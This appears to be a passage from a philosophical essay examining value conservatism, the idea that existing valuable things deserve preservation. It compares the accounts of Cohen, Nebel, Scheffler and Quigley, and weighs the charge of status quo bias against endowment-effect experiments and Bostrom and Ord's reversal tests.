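One rival explanation that O'Brien could not dismiss is that destroying a valuable thing is bad in itself, but we have no further reason to keep existing things. We can call this the mere destruction view. It explains the preference for the second history, since only the first contains a destruction. A maximiser can also accept it, by counting each destruction as a bad event and trying to minimise such events.

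The view that destruction has negative value can imply that it would be better never to create a good thing. Suppose each destruction counts for −5. If an ice sculpture would provide 3 units of value before somebody smashed it, making it would have a net value of −2, so the sculptor should not begin. Most people would think that a short existence is better than none. A conservative can agree by saying that there is no reason to protect the sculpture until it exists, or is at least certain to exist.

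But this answer can lead to preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose that a sculptor has three options:

- She could cast a bronze and keep it, for a total value of 20.
- She could cast the bronze and later melt it down to make something better, for a total of 23.
- She could carve a marble and never cast the bronze, for a total of 22.

Suppose the conservative bias is worth 5 and protects the bronze only when the bronze exists under both options we are comparing. This fits Bader's reading of Cohen, in which the bias applies to things that will exist whichever option we choose. It also fits Chappell's guess that Cohen would not object to time travellers changing the past so that people made a better thing in the first place.

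If she compares keeping the bronze with melting it, the bronze exists either way, so melting counts for only 18 and keeping is better. If she compares melting the bronze with carving the marble, the bias does not apply, and melting is better by 23 to 22. But carving the marble is better than keeping the bronze by 22 to 20. She therefore prefers keeping to melting, melting to carving, and carving to keeping, which makes her preferences non-transitive.

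While all three options are open, the bias does not apply, so she plans to cast the bronze and melt it. Once the bronze exists, however, she has more reason to keep it, and if she does, she ends up with 20, the lowest total of the three. If she foresaw this, she could carve the marble instead, but she would be choosing it only because she could not rely on herself to carry out a plan she thinks is better.

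The mere destruction view avoids the circle by subtracting 5 from melting in every comparison. The marble therefore always ranks first at 22, followed by keeping the bronze at 20 and melting it at 18. A conservative could do the same, but would then have to accept that it is sometimes better never to make a good thing.

### Many small improvements

The same problem arises on a larger scale when one replacement follows another. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a Substack essay, asks whether losing a valuable thing is bad only when it is replaced or for as long as it would have lasted.

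If the loss is bad only once, a large enough gain can outweigh it. In the essay's example, replacing someone is bad by 1,000 units, and you could replace your child with one who would be happier by 1,500 units. The view then implies that you should make the replacement, which conservatives would presumably reject. A reply posted below the essay says that conservatives should be moderates, who accept replacement for a sufficiently better outcome but not for a marginally better one.

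This reply succeeds for statues and colleges, because Cohen always allowed that large gains could outweigh his bias. It is much less convincing for children. But most people would object to replacing a child because of the child's rights or the parents' love, and neither reason requires value conservatism.

A fixed penalty has another problem, which the moderate reply does not solve. Suppose the loss of the old statue counts for −15 and the new one would provide one more unit of value each century than the old one. After fifteen centuries, the gain would make up for the loss. If the new statue will last long enough, even a tiny improvement justifies melting the old one.

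The conservative could say instead that the loss stays bad for as long as the old thing would have existed. The essay's objection to this version starts with a world where one barely happy person lives for ever. In a second world, this person dies after a century and someone slightly happier replaces them. In a third, that successor also dies after a century and is replaced by someone happier still, and so on. The conservative has to say that each added replacement makes things worse. But after enough replacements people are extremely happy, and if "better than" is transitive, the conservative must conclude that this apparent utopia is worse than the first world.

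Another reply is that we should compare whole lives, and that an endless life may contain far more happiness than a blissful century. The reply also holds that a world without death is closer to utopia. That may be true, but it does not explain the same judgements about objects. We can replace the people in the example with a series of ever finer statues, and a statue does not miss out on happiness when the town melts it down.

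Suppose that each new statue adds 1 unit of value per century, and that the absence of a statue that would have stood forever subtracts 2 units per century. If the losses from all the missing statues add up, a hundred replacements add 100 units per century and subtract 200. The conservative then thinks that things are getting worse even as the square becomes more beautiful.

Alternatively, we might compare the first world with the last by counting only the loss of the original statue, since it is the only one that exists in both. That loss stays at 2, so after three replacements the town is better off than if it had never begun. But each replacement is still worse than stopping just before it, because it brings a gain of 1 and a loss of 2. So this way of avoiding the essay's conclusion makes the preferences non-transitive again.

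A more promising suggestion, also from the replies, is to make the penalty a proportion of the value that the lost thing would have gone on to provide. If the proportion is 15%, a replacement must be more than 15% better, however long it will last. This solves the problem of tiny improvements that last for a very long time. It also permits large gains, so the town could replace its statue with one 2.7 times as good. But if sculptors offer the town a hundred statues in turn, each 1% better than the one before, it must refuse the first and will never reach the last, which would also be about 2.7 times as good as the original.

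Conservatives can reasonably resist the whole series more strongly than a direct move to the last statue, because the series destroys a hundred statues and the direct move destroys only one. This defence works well if the town can wait for the last statue. But if sculptors can learn to make it only by making all the others, the town might do better to judge the series as a single plan and accept it. After one replacement, though, the town would have reason to keep the new statue and stop, having lost the original for an improvement of 1%. To get the benefit of the plan, it would have to commit in advance to ignoring reasons that it expects to find convincing.

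Small changes cause the opposite problem for things that can survive them. All Souls could replace one custom a year, with each change so slight that it plainly remained the same college. No single change would destroy the college, so the bias in its favour would never apply, and after a century it might have none of its original customs left. Yet if a reformer had proposed the final result at the start, the fellows might have rejected it as a different college.

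They could guard against this by comparing every proposal with the original college rather than last year's. But then they would have to keep counting old reforms, such as the admission of women, as departures from what they ought to conserve. If they instead accept gradual change as how a college normally survives, Cohen's view gives them a reason to resist a sudden transformation but not a slow one with the same result. That is hard to reconcile with Pugh and colleagues' claim that the speed of a change does not determine whether it is harmful.

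## Why would an existing thing have a claim to be kept?

Whether the fellows of All Souls should resist a slow transformation of the college depends on what gave them a reason to keep it. If the reason comes from the college itself, it should not weaken just because the fellows get used to each change. But a reason that comes from their love of the college may well weaken without anyone having made a mistake.

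Philosophers disagree about why we have reason to keep existing valuable things. Cohen thought the reason comes from respect for those things, and Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, thinks it comes from what valuing them involves. Nebel thinks it depends on what is good for the things themselves, while Quigley thinks it depends on people's psychological attachments.

### Respect for the thing

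Cohen held that if an existing thing is good for its own sake, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it. Nebel calls this view existential conservatism, a name McPherson uses for a broader attitude of appreciation. Cohen based the view on respect, which he thought people fail to show a statue when they treat it only as a container for beauty.

Nebel agrees that we should care about the statue and not only about its beauty, but he doubts that this justifies keeping it. Suppose you own a dress that belonged to Princess Diana and value it for its own sake. You lose it in acquiring another of her dresses, which is equally valuable in the same way. Nebel does not find it obvious that you have more to regret than if both dresses had been merely useful. You could also accept the exchange without thinking of either dress as a vessel for value.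 So Cohen has to explain why respecting a thing involves keeping it.

Sometimes an existing thing seems to have no claim to be kept. Suppose an artist makes a fine chalk drawing on a pavement, knowing that rain will wash it away, and a passer-by offers to seal it with varnish that will preserve it for ever. Nebel thinks we might be sorry to see such a drawing go but still have no reason to make it permanent. Cohen said that it is in the nature of bonfires and shooting stars to disappear. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin suggests that making a conversation or a musical performance last for ever would destroy it or make it less valuable.

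Nebel replies that if we let the drawing fade because sealing it with varnish would make it less valuable, we care about its value and not about the drawing, which is what Cohen objected to in maximisers. Cohen could reply that varnish would destroy the drawing, but that is hard to believe, since all the lines and colours would still be there.

Pleasant sensations raise a similar problem, because they are good for their own sake if anything is, yet we happily give them up for better ones. Nebel sets aside pleasures that are responses to something else of value, such as parents' pleasure in a child's success. Parents should not welcome a sudden end to that pleasure to make room for a greater pleasure in a meal, but that is because of the child.

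The best objection to Cohen is that he asserts a reason without explaining it. He could reply that the reason is basic and that explanations have to stop somewhere. Sass thinks this reply arguably begs the question against maximisers, who want to know why we should ever give up value to keep a thing. The reply would also be more convincing if the principle had no exceptions. If drawings and sensations are exceptions, whatever distinguishes statues from them seems more likely to be the source of the reason.

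### Valuing and acquaintance

Scheffler tries to explain this claim by looking at the people who value the thing. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he distinguishes valuing a thing from believing that it is valuable. Someone who dislikes opera may recognise that the local opera house is valuable and still feel little when it closes. People who value the opera house will be upset, and they will think they have reasons to protect it that they do not have for other, equally good opera houses.

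Nebel calls the resulting view attitudinal conservatism. On this view, if we value something worth valuing, we have reason to preserve it, even when something of equal or greater value could replace it.

According to Scheffler, everyone who values anything has some bias towards existing things, even without a separate principle about how to treat them. He argues that we can value a thing only if we are attached to it, that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with, and that we can be acquainted only with what exists or has existed. The townspeople may expect to value the new statue as much as the old one, but they can't value it yet.

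This account deals well with the cases that were difficult for Cohen's. We value the chalk drawing partly because it will fade, so we need not think we have a reason to stop it fading. We want pleasant sensations but are not attached to particular ones, though we may be attached to kinds of pleasure. Nebel suggests that if people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but became better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure, we could reasonably regret the loss even if they felt better overall.

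The account seems to leave out some of our reasons to preserve things. Nebel does not value opera, Christianity or Slavic literature, but he thinks he has some reason to preserve them. An obvious reply is that their loss would harm the people who do value them, and everyone has reason to prevent harm. Quigley finds this convincing and thinks it odd that Nebel still counts the case as a problem.

But Nebel also considers a harder case. Suppose that losing the opera house would make way for something its regular visitors would come to love even more, leaving them just barely better off. Nebel thinks he should still save the opera house if he easily can, and the reason can't be that this spares the visitors a net harm. Perhaps the reason is that the visitors, not Nebel, should decide whether to make the exchange. But that would be a reason to respect people's choices, and it wouldn't show that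 the opera house itself has a claim to be kept.

A more serious objection is that attitudinal conservatism gives no one a reason to preserve things that nobody values. If valuing something requires acquaintance with it, nobody can value a distant planet that no one has visited. Yet Nebel thinks we would have reason to preserve such a planet even if destroying it would make way for a more beautiful one.

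Quigley answers that this is not an everyday intuition, so it is not part of the common disposition Cohen set out to explain. He also suggests that beautiful things in remote places may deserve to be preserved, but no more than new ones deserve to be created. This seems plausible, since most of us would object if someone blew up a planet for no reason, but it is much less clear that we would object if a slightly better planet took its place.

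### What is good for the thing

Nebel's own view, object-affecting conservatism, starts from a disagreement with G. E. Moore about what value is. Moore thought that goodness is a single property that people's lives and other things can have in larger or smaller amounts, much like mass. If we replace a three-gram weight with another, we lose no mass. If Moore is right, replacing one person with another whose life is just as good would likewise lose no goodness. Nebel finds this picture deeply unattractive because it makes people mere containers for goodness.

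Nebel instead distinguishes two kinds of value. A thing has status-value if it is worth caring about for its own sake, as people are. It has a good of its own if things can go better or worse for it. One person's good is distinct from another's, so a gain for one does not give back what the other has lost. Nebel argues that if a thing is worth caring about for its own sake, we have reason to want things to go well for it. His resulting principle is that we have reason to preserve a thing that has status-value when and because being preserved is good for it, even if something no less worth caring about could replace it. The principle has something in common with Bader's suggestion that value may be inseparable from the things that have it.

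To explain why the replacement does not have an equal claim, Nebel relies on a principle that many philosophers accept about people, that coming into existence cannot be better for someone than never existing. If a couple decide not to have a child, there is no child who has missed out. Similarly, melting the old statue is bad for it, but if the town never casts the new one, there is no statue for which that is bad.

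Nebel argues that preservation can be good for a thing even if existing can't be better for it than never existing, because we should compare whole lives. A woman who lives to eighty may have a better life than she would have had if she had died at forty, and a friendship may be better as a whole for lasting longer. So his principle gives no obvious reason to prefer either of the Mirrored Histories in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, since the same thing exists for equally long in both.

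Because this reason does not depend on anyone's acquaintance or love, it can apply to the unvisited planet and to other people's opera house. But it applies only to things worth caring about for their own sake. That excludes the Nazi Party, even though things can go well for it, and a pleasant sensation, which we want for the sake of the person who feels it. The chalk drawing may be worth caring about in this way, and scrubbing it out after an hour would be bad for it. But lasting for ever might not be good for it, if what is good for a work of art depends on what the artist intended.

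Nebel points to theories on which things can be good or bad for a statue or a planet, though many readers will doubt this. On Richard Kraut's theory, something can be good for an artefact by making it better able to serve its purpose. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that human wants determine what is good for inanimate objects that are not artefacts, but human wants seem a poor guide to what is good for a planet nobody has heard of.

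Nebel does not insist on these theories. Someone who thinks that only sentient beings have a good can accept his principle for people and animals, and then either add attitudinal conservatism for statues or conclude that we have no special reason to keep them. This is a fair defence, but it makes the principle much less useful for explaining Cohen's cases, which were mostly about artworks and institutions.

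Quigley doubts that status-value explains what people feel, because most people happily eat pigs from factory farms, even though a pig has a far more secure claim to such a status than a painting does. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Nebel is asking what reasons we have, not why people behave as they do, and people could be right about paintings but wrong about pigs. Quigley also asks why, if an ecosystem does have this status, we should not simply say that it has moral rights or something like them.

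### Attachment and contentment

Quigley shares Scheffler's focus on people but loosens the account by replacing acquaintance with familiarity, which comes in degrees and grows as we pay attention to a thing. A person may become deeply familiar with a car by spending months rebuilding its engine, while someone absorbed in work may live in a house for years and form little attachment to it. Quigley also drops the requirement that we believe the thing is valuable. Cohen was attached to a pencil eraser that he knew was nothing special, and Quigley sees no reason to explain this attachment differently from attachment to a painting.

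Quigley's principle is roughly that we have reason to favour a thing someone is attached to over one nobody is attached to, because breaking an attachment causes pain, which matters morally. On its own, this would make attachment like a fear of flying, which is a good reason to take the train but also something we might want to cure. So he adds a justification based on Cohen's idea of accepting the given. People who are always ready to leave their spouse for a slightly better one may be less happy than people who are content with the spouse they have, even if each change is an improvement. It is therefore good to be somewhat disposed to treat parts of our lives as settled.

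Quigley acknowledges that this justification is awkward, because much of the benefit of contentment comes from not making comparisons at all. A husband who assesses an alternative and then stays because restlessness makes people unhappy has already lost some of that benefit. But people who never made comparisons would put up with anything.

Quigley suggests two ways to picture a reasonable balance. We might count familiar things at, say, 1.2 times their real value, so that fewer choices seem close enough to be worth thinking about. Or we might think about alternatives only once our situation becomes bad enough, and more conservative people would tolerate a worse situation before they did so.

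McPherson understands accepting the given as a form of gratitude, which may appeal to readers who find contentment too modest a basis. McPherson draws on a passage by the philosopher David Wiggins, which Cohen also quoted, about the belief that everything in the world is ours for the taking. McPherson argues that if nothing outside our own will limits what we may choose, our choices come to seem less important, and we may start to wonder why we should want anything. Quigley could accept this too, since he allows that accepting the given may be good in itself and not just for our happiness.

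The main objection to Quigley is that a maximiser can accept everything he says about attachment. In the purest version of the town's choice, the new statue is better even after we subtract the grief of everyone who loved the old one. If it is still better after we also subtract any damage to the residents' contentment, the maximiser will melt the old statue. Cohen thought there would still be some reason to keep it.

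Quigley accepts that conservatism and maximising value do not ultimately conflict. He counts it in his favour that he explains the conservative disposition without assuming conservatism, and he allows that we might in principle discover that we should get rid of the disposition. He also mentions a possible duty to accept the given, and someone who believes in that duty could still find a reason to keep the statue. Without such a duty, Quigley has explained why people hesitate in the pure case but has not shown that they are right to.

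### The same cases under each account

The table shows which way each account's own reason points. Other reasons could outweigh it.

| Case | Existential (Cohen) | Attitudinal (Scheffler) | Object-affecting | Attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pavement drawing that could last for ever | Keep it | Let it fade | Keep it only until it is due to fade | Keep it if someone is attached to it |
| A sensation that could give way to a better one | Keep it | Take the better one | Take the better one | Take the better one |
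| A lost book by Aristotle, replaced by a forgery | Keep the forgery | Restore the original if people are still attached to it | Probably restore the original | Favour whichever people are more attached to |
| An unvisited planet | Keep it | No reason | Keep it, if a planet has a good of its own | No reason |
| Something that others love and you don't | Keep it | Keep it only to spare them harm | Keep it for its own sake | Keep it to spare them pain |

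Quigley's account gives a less clear-cut answer about the drawing than Scheffler's does. A tourist who sees it once is unlikely to become attached to it, but a neighbour who walks past every day might, and would then have some reason to save it even though the artist meant it to fade. Sensations are easier for the account to handle, because most are over before anyone could grow familiar with them.

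### When the replacement has already happened

The case of Aristotle's book raises what philosophers call the restoration problem. If a good thing has just been replaced, does the reason for keeping things now favour the replacement?

Cohen's view gives extra weight to things that already exist, so, as Bader pointed out, a replacement gets that weight too once it exists. Suppose the town melts its old statue and replaces it with a new one, and the next day someone finds a way to bring the old statue back by giving up the new one. Cohen's bias would seem to count against bringing it back, yet we would expect the people who opposed the exchange to want to undo it.

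Nebel gives two examples. In one, we discover a second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, but it turns out to be a fake by the medieval philosopher Averroes. Nebel thinks we would have reason to destroy the fake if we could get Aristotle's lost book in its place. In the other, All Souls accepts outside funding, admits undergraduates, hosts kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. Just afterwards, we have a chance to reverse the changes. Cohen would surely have wanted to reverse them, but existential conservatism gives us some reason to keep the college as it now is, if it still has some value of its own. Quigley notes that Cohen accepted this implication, saw it as a shortcoming, and looked to personal valuing for an answer.

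Quigley agrees that restoration is a serious problem for Cohen but thinks that Nebel's examples are badly chosen. A record label that hosts birthday parties is plausibly worse than the old All Souls, and a fake Aristotle than a real one, so a maximiser would restore the originals too. To find out whether there is a distinctive reason to restore things, we have to suppose that the replacement is at least as good. Quigley thinks that even if the reforms had made All Souls slightly better, a conservative should want to press a button that would bring back the college as it was last week, though he grants that not everyone will agree.

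This version is a problem for Nebel's own view. He says that resuming its existence might be good for the original, but that we might also have some reason not to destroy the replacement. In his two examples he decides between them by saying that the original is more worth caring about, but Quigley's version rules that out. If anything, the new college may have the better claim, because the old All Souls has already had several centuries and the new one would have had only a week.

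Attachment gives a clearer answer. Fellows who loved the old college last week still love it, and they have had no time to grow attached to the new one, so they have reason to press the button. As the years pass, they will get used to the new college and the old one will mean less to them, and eventually they will have more reason to leave things as they are. Quigley thinks conservative feelings do fade gradually in this way. Nebel had described much the same pattern on Scheffler's behalf and found it reasonable, since we can't be expected to stay loyal for ever to whatever we valued first.

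However, Nebel also worried that the fellows might be attached only to their memory of the old college, since once it has gone there is nothing left to be acquainted with. If attachment to a memory can give them a reason to bring something back, attachment to an idea should be able to give people a reason to create something that has never existed. That would remove the difference between past and future things that was supposed to explain why we favour what exists.

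Quigley accepts this conclusion. Suppose someone has spent many years designing a dream home, down to the decor. It seems better to build them that house than a very different one of slightly greater value, even if we could predict that they would eventually like the other house slightly more. Here the reason that usually supports keeping existing things supports creating something that has never existed. Such cases are unusual because existing things are much easier to become familiar with. We often can't help noticing them, as when a person takes in a stray dog for a few days and becomes attached to it without wanting to. We can know past things well too, but imagined things tend to keep changing in our minds.

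This removes Nebel's difficulty but makes the view less conservative. A reformer who has spent twenty years planning a new All Souls has the same kind of reason to build it as the fellows have to keep the old one. The fellows' reasons will usually be stronger because there are more fellows and they know their college better, but the reasons of a devoted enough group of reformers could outweigh those of a few indifferent fellows.

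The account is also less helpful in the Aristotle case. No living person has read the lost book, while scholars who had worked on the forgery for decades might be very attached to it. Quigley points out that we can learn about things that disappeared long before we were born, but we know little about this book's contents. Our wish to have it back probably has more to do with its importance, which a maximiser can also count.

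Some conservatives would deny that they have any reason to press the button. McPherson quotes Michael Oakeshott, who thought that to be conservative is to "delight in what is present" rather than in what used to be. McPherson contrasts this with wanting to return to a golden age, which he thinks involves rejecting the world as it is. But undoing last week's reform is hardly a return to a golden age, though reviving the college of 1750 might be. If these cases differ only in degree, an account on which the reason to bring back the old thing fades over time fits them better than one on which it vanishes as soon as the thing is gone.

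### Whose reason it is, and for how long

Cohen and Nebel treat the reason to keep All Souls as agent-neutral, so a tourist has it as much as the fellows do. Scheffler holds that only people who value the college have it. Quigley's account falls in between, because the fellows would feel the pain of losing the college, but everyone else has a reason not to cause that pain.

The accounts also differ on how long the reason to keep a thing lasts. On Cohen's account it lasts as long as the thing does, while on Nebel's it can end earlier, as it does for the chalk drawing. A reason based on valuing or attachment lasts as long as people go on caring about the thing, so it can outlast the thing or end while the thing is still in good condition.

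This matters when someone stands to gain by waiting. Suppose a developer buys a fine old theatre and keeps it locked for fifty years, until hardly anyone alive has been inside. On Quigley's account, the developer has weakened the reason to keep the theatre. Scheffler's account implies something similar, unless people can come to value the theatre from photographs and their grandparents' stories. Cohen and Nebel can say that the theatre deserves to be kept as much as it ever did.

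The slow reform of All Souls works in the same way, even if nobody intends it to. If each generation grows attached to the college it finds, nobody loses much that they love. Anyone who wants to defend the old customs by appealing to attachment must do so while some fellows still remember them.

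## Is the preference for what exists only status quo bias?

If each generation of fellows grows attached to whichever college it finds, its wish to keep that college may be better evidence about human psychology than about what deserves to be kept. *Against Conservatism About Value* charges that value conservatism is status quo bias turned into a theory. Status quo bias is an unjustified preference for a state of affairs because it is the present one.

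The charge of status quo bias, if correct, weakens Cohen's case but does not show that he was wrong. If a thermometer reads 20 degrees whatever the weather, its reading is no evidence that today is warm, though today may still be warm. Similarly, if people would hesitate to melt the old statue whether or not they had a reason to keep it, their hesitation is no evidence of a reason. Cohen relied heavily on such reactions.

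### Mugs and chocolate

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that the economist Jack Knetsch ran with three classes at the University of Victoria, reported in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (Knetsch 1989). In one class, 76 students each received a coffee mug, filled in a short questionnaire, and could then exchange the mug for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. In another, 87 students received the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug. To trade, students only had to hold up a piece of coloured paper. In the third class, 55 students started with neither item and chose one.

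In the third group, 56% chose the mug. But 89% of the students who started with a mug kept it, and only 10% of those who started with chocolate traded it for a mug. Chance had decided who started with what, so the classes should have had roughly similar tastes. Economists use the term "endowment effect" for this tendency to value a thing more once we own it.

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, looked for the same effect in a market. In their first experiment, half of a class of 44 Cornell students received mugs and the other half could buy them. If owning a mug made no difference to its value, about half the mugs should have been sold. Over four rounds, students made only a fifth of the expected trades and did not trade more with practice.

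To check whether the students misunderstood the rules or disliked bargaining, the experimenters first ran the same market with tokens that students could redeem for fixed sums of money. Those trades matched the prediction almost exactly. The students therefore showed no reluctance to part with something they valued only for the cash, which is how Cohen thought we should treat a banknote. They were reluctant to part with mugs, though hardly because they thought the mugs good for their own sake.

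Another experiment, with 77 students, separated reluctance to sell from reluctance to pay. Sellers owned a mug and stated which prices they would accept for it. Buyers stated what they would pay. Choosers, who had no mug, said at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers would both go home with either a mug or cash, yet sellers valued the mug more than twice as highly. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler attribute the gap to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

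Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *Asymmetries in Exchange Behavior Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Prospect Theory*, call Knetsch's discovery important but reject the usual conclusion about loss aversion. Students in Knetsch's experiment may instead have kept the gift because they took it as a hint about which item was better, or because they felt it would be rude to hand it back in front of the class. The second explanation fits the mug markets less well, because students there wrote their answers on forms.

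*Inertia and loss aversion* (2006) raises the possibility that people who hardly care which item they have don't bother to swap. Such inertia would explain the coloured papers better than the prices, since sellers and choosers filled in much the same form.

### Choices on paper

People also favour the status quo in hypothetical choices, where they own none of the options. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a series of imaginary decisions. Some students saw a neutral list of options, while others saw the same list with one option described as the present arrangement. In one problem, a safety commission had to divide its budget between cars and highways. When four options were listed neutrally, 18% of students chose to give 70% to cars and 30% to highways. When that was the existing division, 52% chose it, compared with 16% when the existing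 division was a different one.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised their results with a simple formula. If *N* is the share of people who choose an option from a neutral list, the share who choose it as the status quo is roughly

0.17 + 0.83*N*.

If two options are equally popular on a neutral list, making one of them the status quo raises its share from 50% to about 59%. An option that 90% of people already favour gains less than two points. The bias therefore has the most influence when people have no strong preference, as in the cases value conservatives like to discuss, such as a choice between two statues of nearly equal merit.

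Real arrangements produce similar results. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the group with reliable service, 60.2% preferred what they had and 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with less reliable service, 58.3% preferred what they had and 5.8% preferred the more reliable service. Attachment to the power cuts themselves probably doesn't explain either group's preference.

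Samuelson and Zeckhauser also mention a small German town that had to move to make way for a mine. Planners offered scores of layouts, and the residents chose one very much like the old town's winding plan. Samuelson and Zeckhauser treat this as status quo bias because the old plan was probably inefficient. But the residents may have valued those streets as the setting of their lives, and a modern grid could not have given them that. We can't tell from the choice alone which explanation is right.

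Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the imaginary decisions with two samples of just over 300 Americans each. They judged the original study to have too few participants to measure its effects reliably. They found the bias again in the problems about safety budgets, investments and college jobs, but little or no sign of it in a choice of car colour.

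They suggest this is because changing the colour takes only a word to the dealer, whereas someone changing jobs might expect to lose friends or dislike the new place. If so, part of what looks like status quo bias is ordinary caution. The budget problem, which produced the strongest effect, is harder to explain this way, though participants may have assumed that cutting a programme would disrupt its work.

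Psychologists have also found that people tend to assume that existing things are good and that older things are better. Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall call these tendencies the existence and longevity biases. They distinguish these biases from the better-known tendency to like what we see often, since a thing can exist without our seeing it often. Such a bias would give the maximiser a simple explanation of why the townspeople might still privately rate the old statue higher.

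### The reversal tests

People can rarely tell by introspection whether one of their preferences is biased, so Bostrom and Ord propose two tests. They designed the tests for debates about human enhancement, but the tests apply more widely.

Suppose All Souls has 80 fellows, and some of them oppose a plan to grow to 90 because they think it would make the college worse. The reversal test goes as follows:

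1. We ask the opponents whether the college would be better with 70 fellows.
2. If they say no, they are claiming that 80 is a local optimum, meaning that a small change in either direction would make things worse.
3. We ask them why. If they have no good answer, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

The reasoning is that a college could be many different sizes and few of them are likely to be local optima, so it would be a coincidence if history had settled on one. But coincidences happen, and sometimes there is a good explanation, such as a dining hall that seats exactly 80. Bostrom and Ord accept that making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, because clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of our present height. Failing the test is therefore a reason to suspect bias, not proof of it. The test is also less decisive about large changes, since a wide range of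 sizes is more likely to contain an optimum.

The opponents might say that 90 would be a fine size but that getting there would be too disruptive. The double reversal test takes account of such costs:

1. A flood ruins ten sets of rooms, which would reduce the college to 70. We ask whether it should build ten new sets to stay at 80, and the opponents say yes.
2. Years later, builders restore the old rooms, and the college will grow to 90 unless the fellows vote to close some. We ask whether they should.
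3. If the opponents say no, they are accepting the college of 90 that they originally opposed, so there is a strong case that growing would have been good in the first place.

In Bostrom and Ord's version, a poison in the water lowers everyone's intelligence, a permanent therapy makes up for the loss, and the poison later clears.

This second test separates two meanings of "the status quo": the college's present size and whatever will happen if nobody acts. Conserving a thing can require action, so a fellow who cherished the college as a community of 80 should be willing to vote to close the rooms. A fellow who would accept growth to 90 by default but would never vote for it is probably favouring inaction, and Cohen's view gives no special support to that.

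Neither test applies neatly to the statue, because both concern quantities that we can raise or lower. The nearest equivalent is to reverse the history, so that the town has always owned the finer statue and a sculptor offers to melt it down to make the one the town actually owns. People who thought the actual statue better would accept this offer and refuse the original one. A maximiser who thought the actual statue slightly worse would do the opposite. A value conservative would refuse both offers, which shows that their preference depends on which statue exists. But Cohen said so himself, and the dispute is about whether that dependence is a mistake.

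Bostrom and Ord also limit their tests to judgements about overall consequences, and Cohen argued that this limit meant the tests did not apply to him. In an earlier paper, *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Nebel replies that the limit does not exempt Cohen, because someone can deny that consequences are all that matter and still think that the world is better, in one respect, when people do what they have reason to do.

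### When the bias is rational

Nebel argues mainly that status quo bias can be rational. He uses the term for a tendency to prefer something because it is the status quo, whether or not the preference is justified. If Cohen is right, we have a reason to preserve the old statue that we would not have if it did not already exist. A person who responded to that reason would show every sign of status quo bias without making a mistake.

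Such a person can also answer the reversal test by saying that both enlarging and shrinking the college might damage a valuable way of life that exists now. Nebel calls this only a "partial rescue", because the benefits of a change may still outweigh the reason against it.

Such preferences need not be contradictory either. A person may prefer *x* to *y* while *x* exists, and *y* to *x* while *y* exists. It would be irrational to hold both preferences at once, but this person holds them at different times.

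Nebel's defence does not cover every attachment to the present. He imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right side of the road at no cost, replacing the signs and giving drivers vivid memories of having always driven there. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, and Nebel agrees that such a preference seems arbitrary, because nothing about driving on the left makes it worth preferring for its own sake. He takes a similar view of the American customers who protested when Coca-Cola replaced its recipe in 1985, unless the drink had become a valuable part of their culture. By this standard, most of the preferences in the experiments are also unjustified.

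He also distinguishes reasons to prefer something from the benefits of having the preference. A short child who dreams of being the world's best basketball player might be happier with another ambition, but that would not make the other life better. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that our attachment to the status quo probably has some lasting adaptive value. That would show only that the attachment is useful, not that the things we are attached to are worth keeping.

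Nebel's reply assumes the principle in dispute. He says he offers no new argument for Cohen's view, only an account of what would follow from it. So he can block the step from "this preference depends on the status quo" to "this preference is irrational", but he can't restore the intuition as evidence for conservatism, because a biased person would have it even if conservatism were false. Nebel himself warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise a dislike of change.

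His case gains some support because the town's choice differs from the clearest examples of bias. Bostrom and Ord describe a problem in which a disease threatens 600 people. 72% of respondents preferred a programme that would certainly save 200 to a gamble, but only 22% did when researchers described the same programme as one under which 400 would die. The outcomes were identical, so those respondents were reacting to the wording. But melting an old statue and never making a new one differ in more than wording, because only melting destroys something.

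### Friends we haven't met

In the last of three lectures at the University of Oxford (2015), Scheffler considered whether conservatism involves an irrational bias about time. He accepted that some status quo bias is irrational, but he could see no alternative to being more attached to existing things than to future ones. Nobody could be as attached to the friends they will make in ten years as to the friends they have, or to unwritten novels as to ones they have read. A critic might reply that we should give up attachments altogether, but that would be an objection to attachment itself and would give us no reason to spread our attachments evenly over time.

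This seems right about feelings, but it doesn't settle what we should do. A woman considering a move to another city can't miss people she hasn't met, but she can predict that she will love some of them. The critic of conservatism need only ask her to give those future friendships their proper weight. Scheffler can reply that the woman's present friends give her separate reasons to stay. That is plausible for friends, because she owes them loyalty, but it is less obvious that anyone owes loyalty to objects such as statues.

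### How much of the intuition survives?

The mug experiments are a poor model of Cohen's cases. A student who trades a mug for chocolate hands it back to the experimenter. Nothing of value is destroyed, so Cohen's claim about particular valuing gives the student no reason to refuse. At most, the student has a personal attachment to a mug worth about five dollars that they have owned for a few minutes. Bostrom and Ord allow that such an attachment may be a brute fact about human emotions and not an error. The endowment effect also concerns our own possessions, so it can't explain why someone who has never been to Florence would want to save the *David*.

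The existence bias is a more serious threat because it does not depend on ownership, so it could affect our judgements about the *David* and even about a distant planet. However, it should also make us favour existing things that have no value of their own, whereas Cohen's principle covers only valuable things. The evidence is mixed. People readily exchange tokens, which fits Cohen's view, but they also favour the existing division of an imaginary budget, which his view does not explain.

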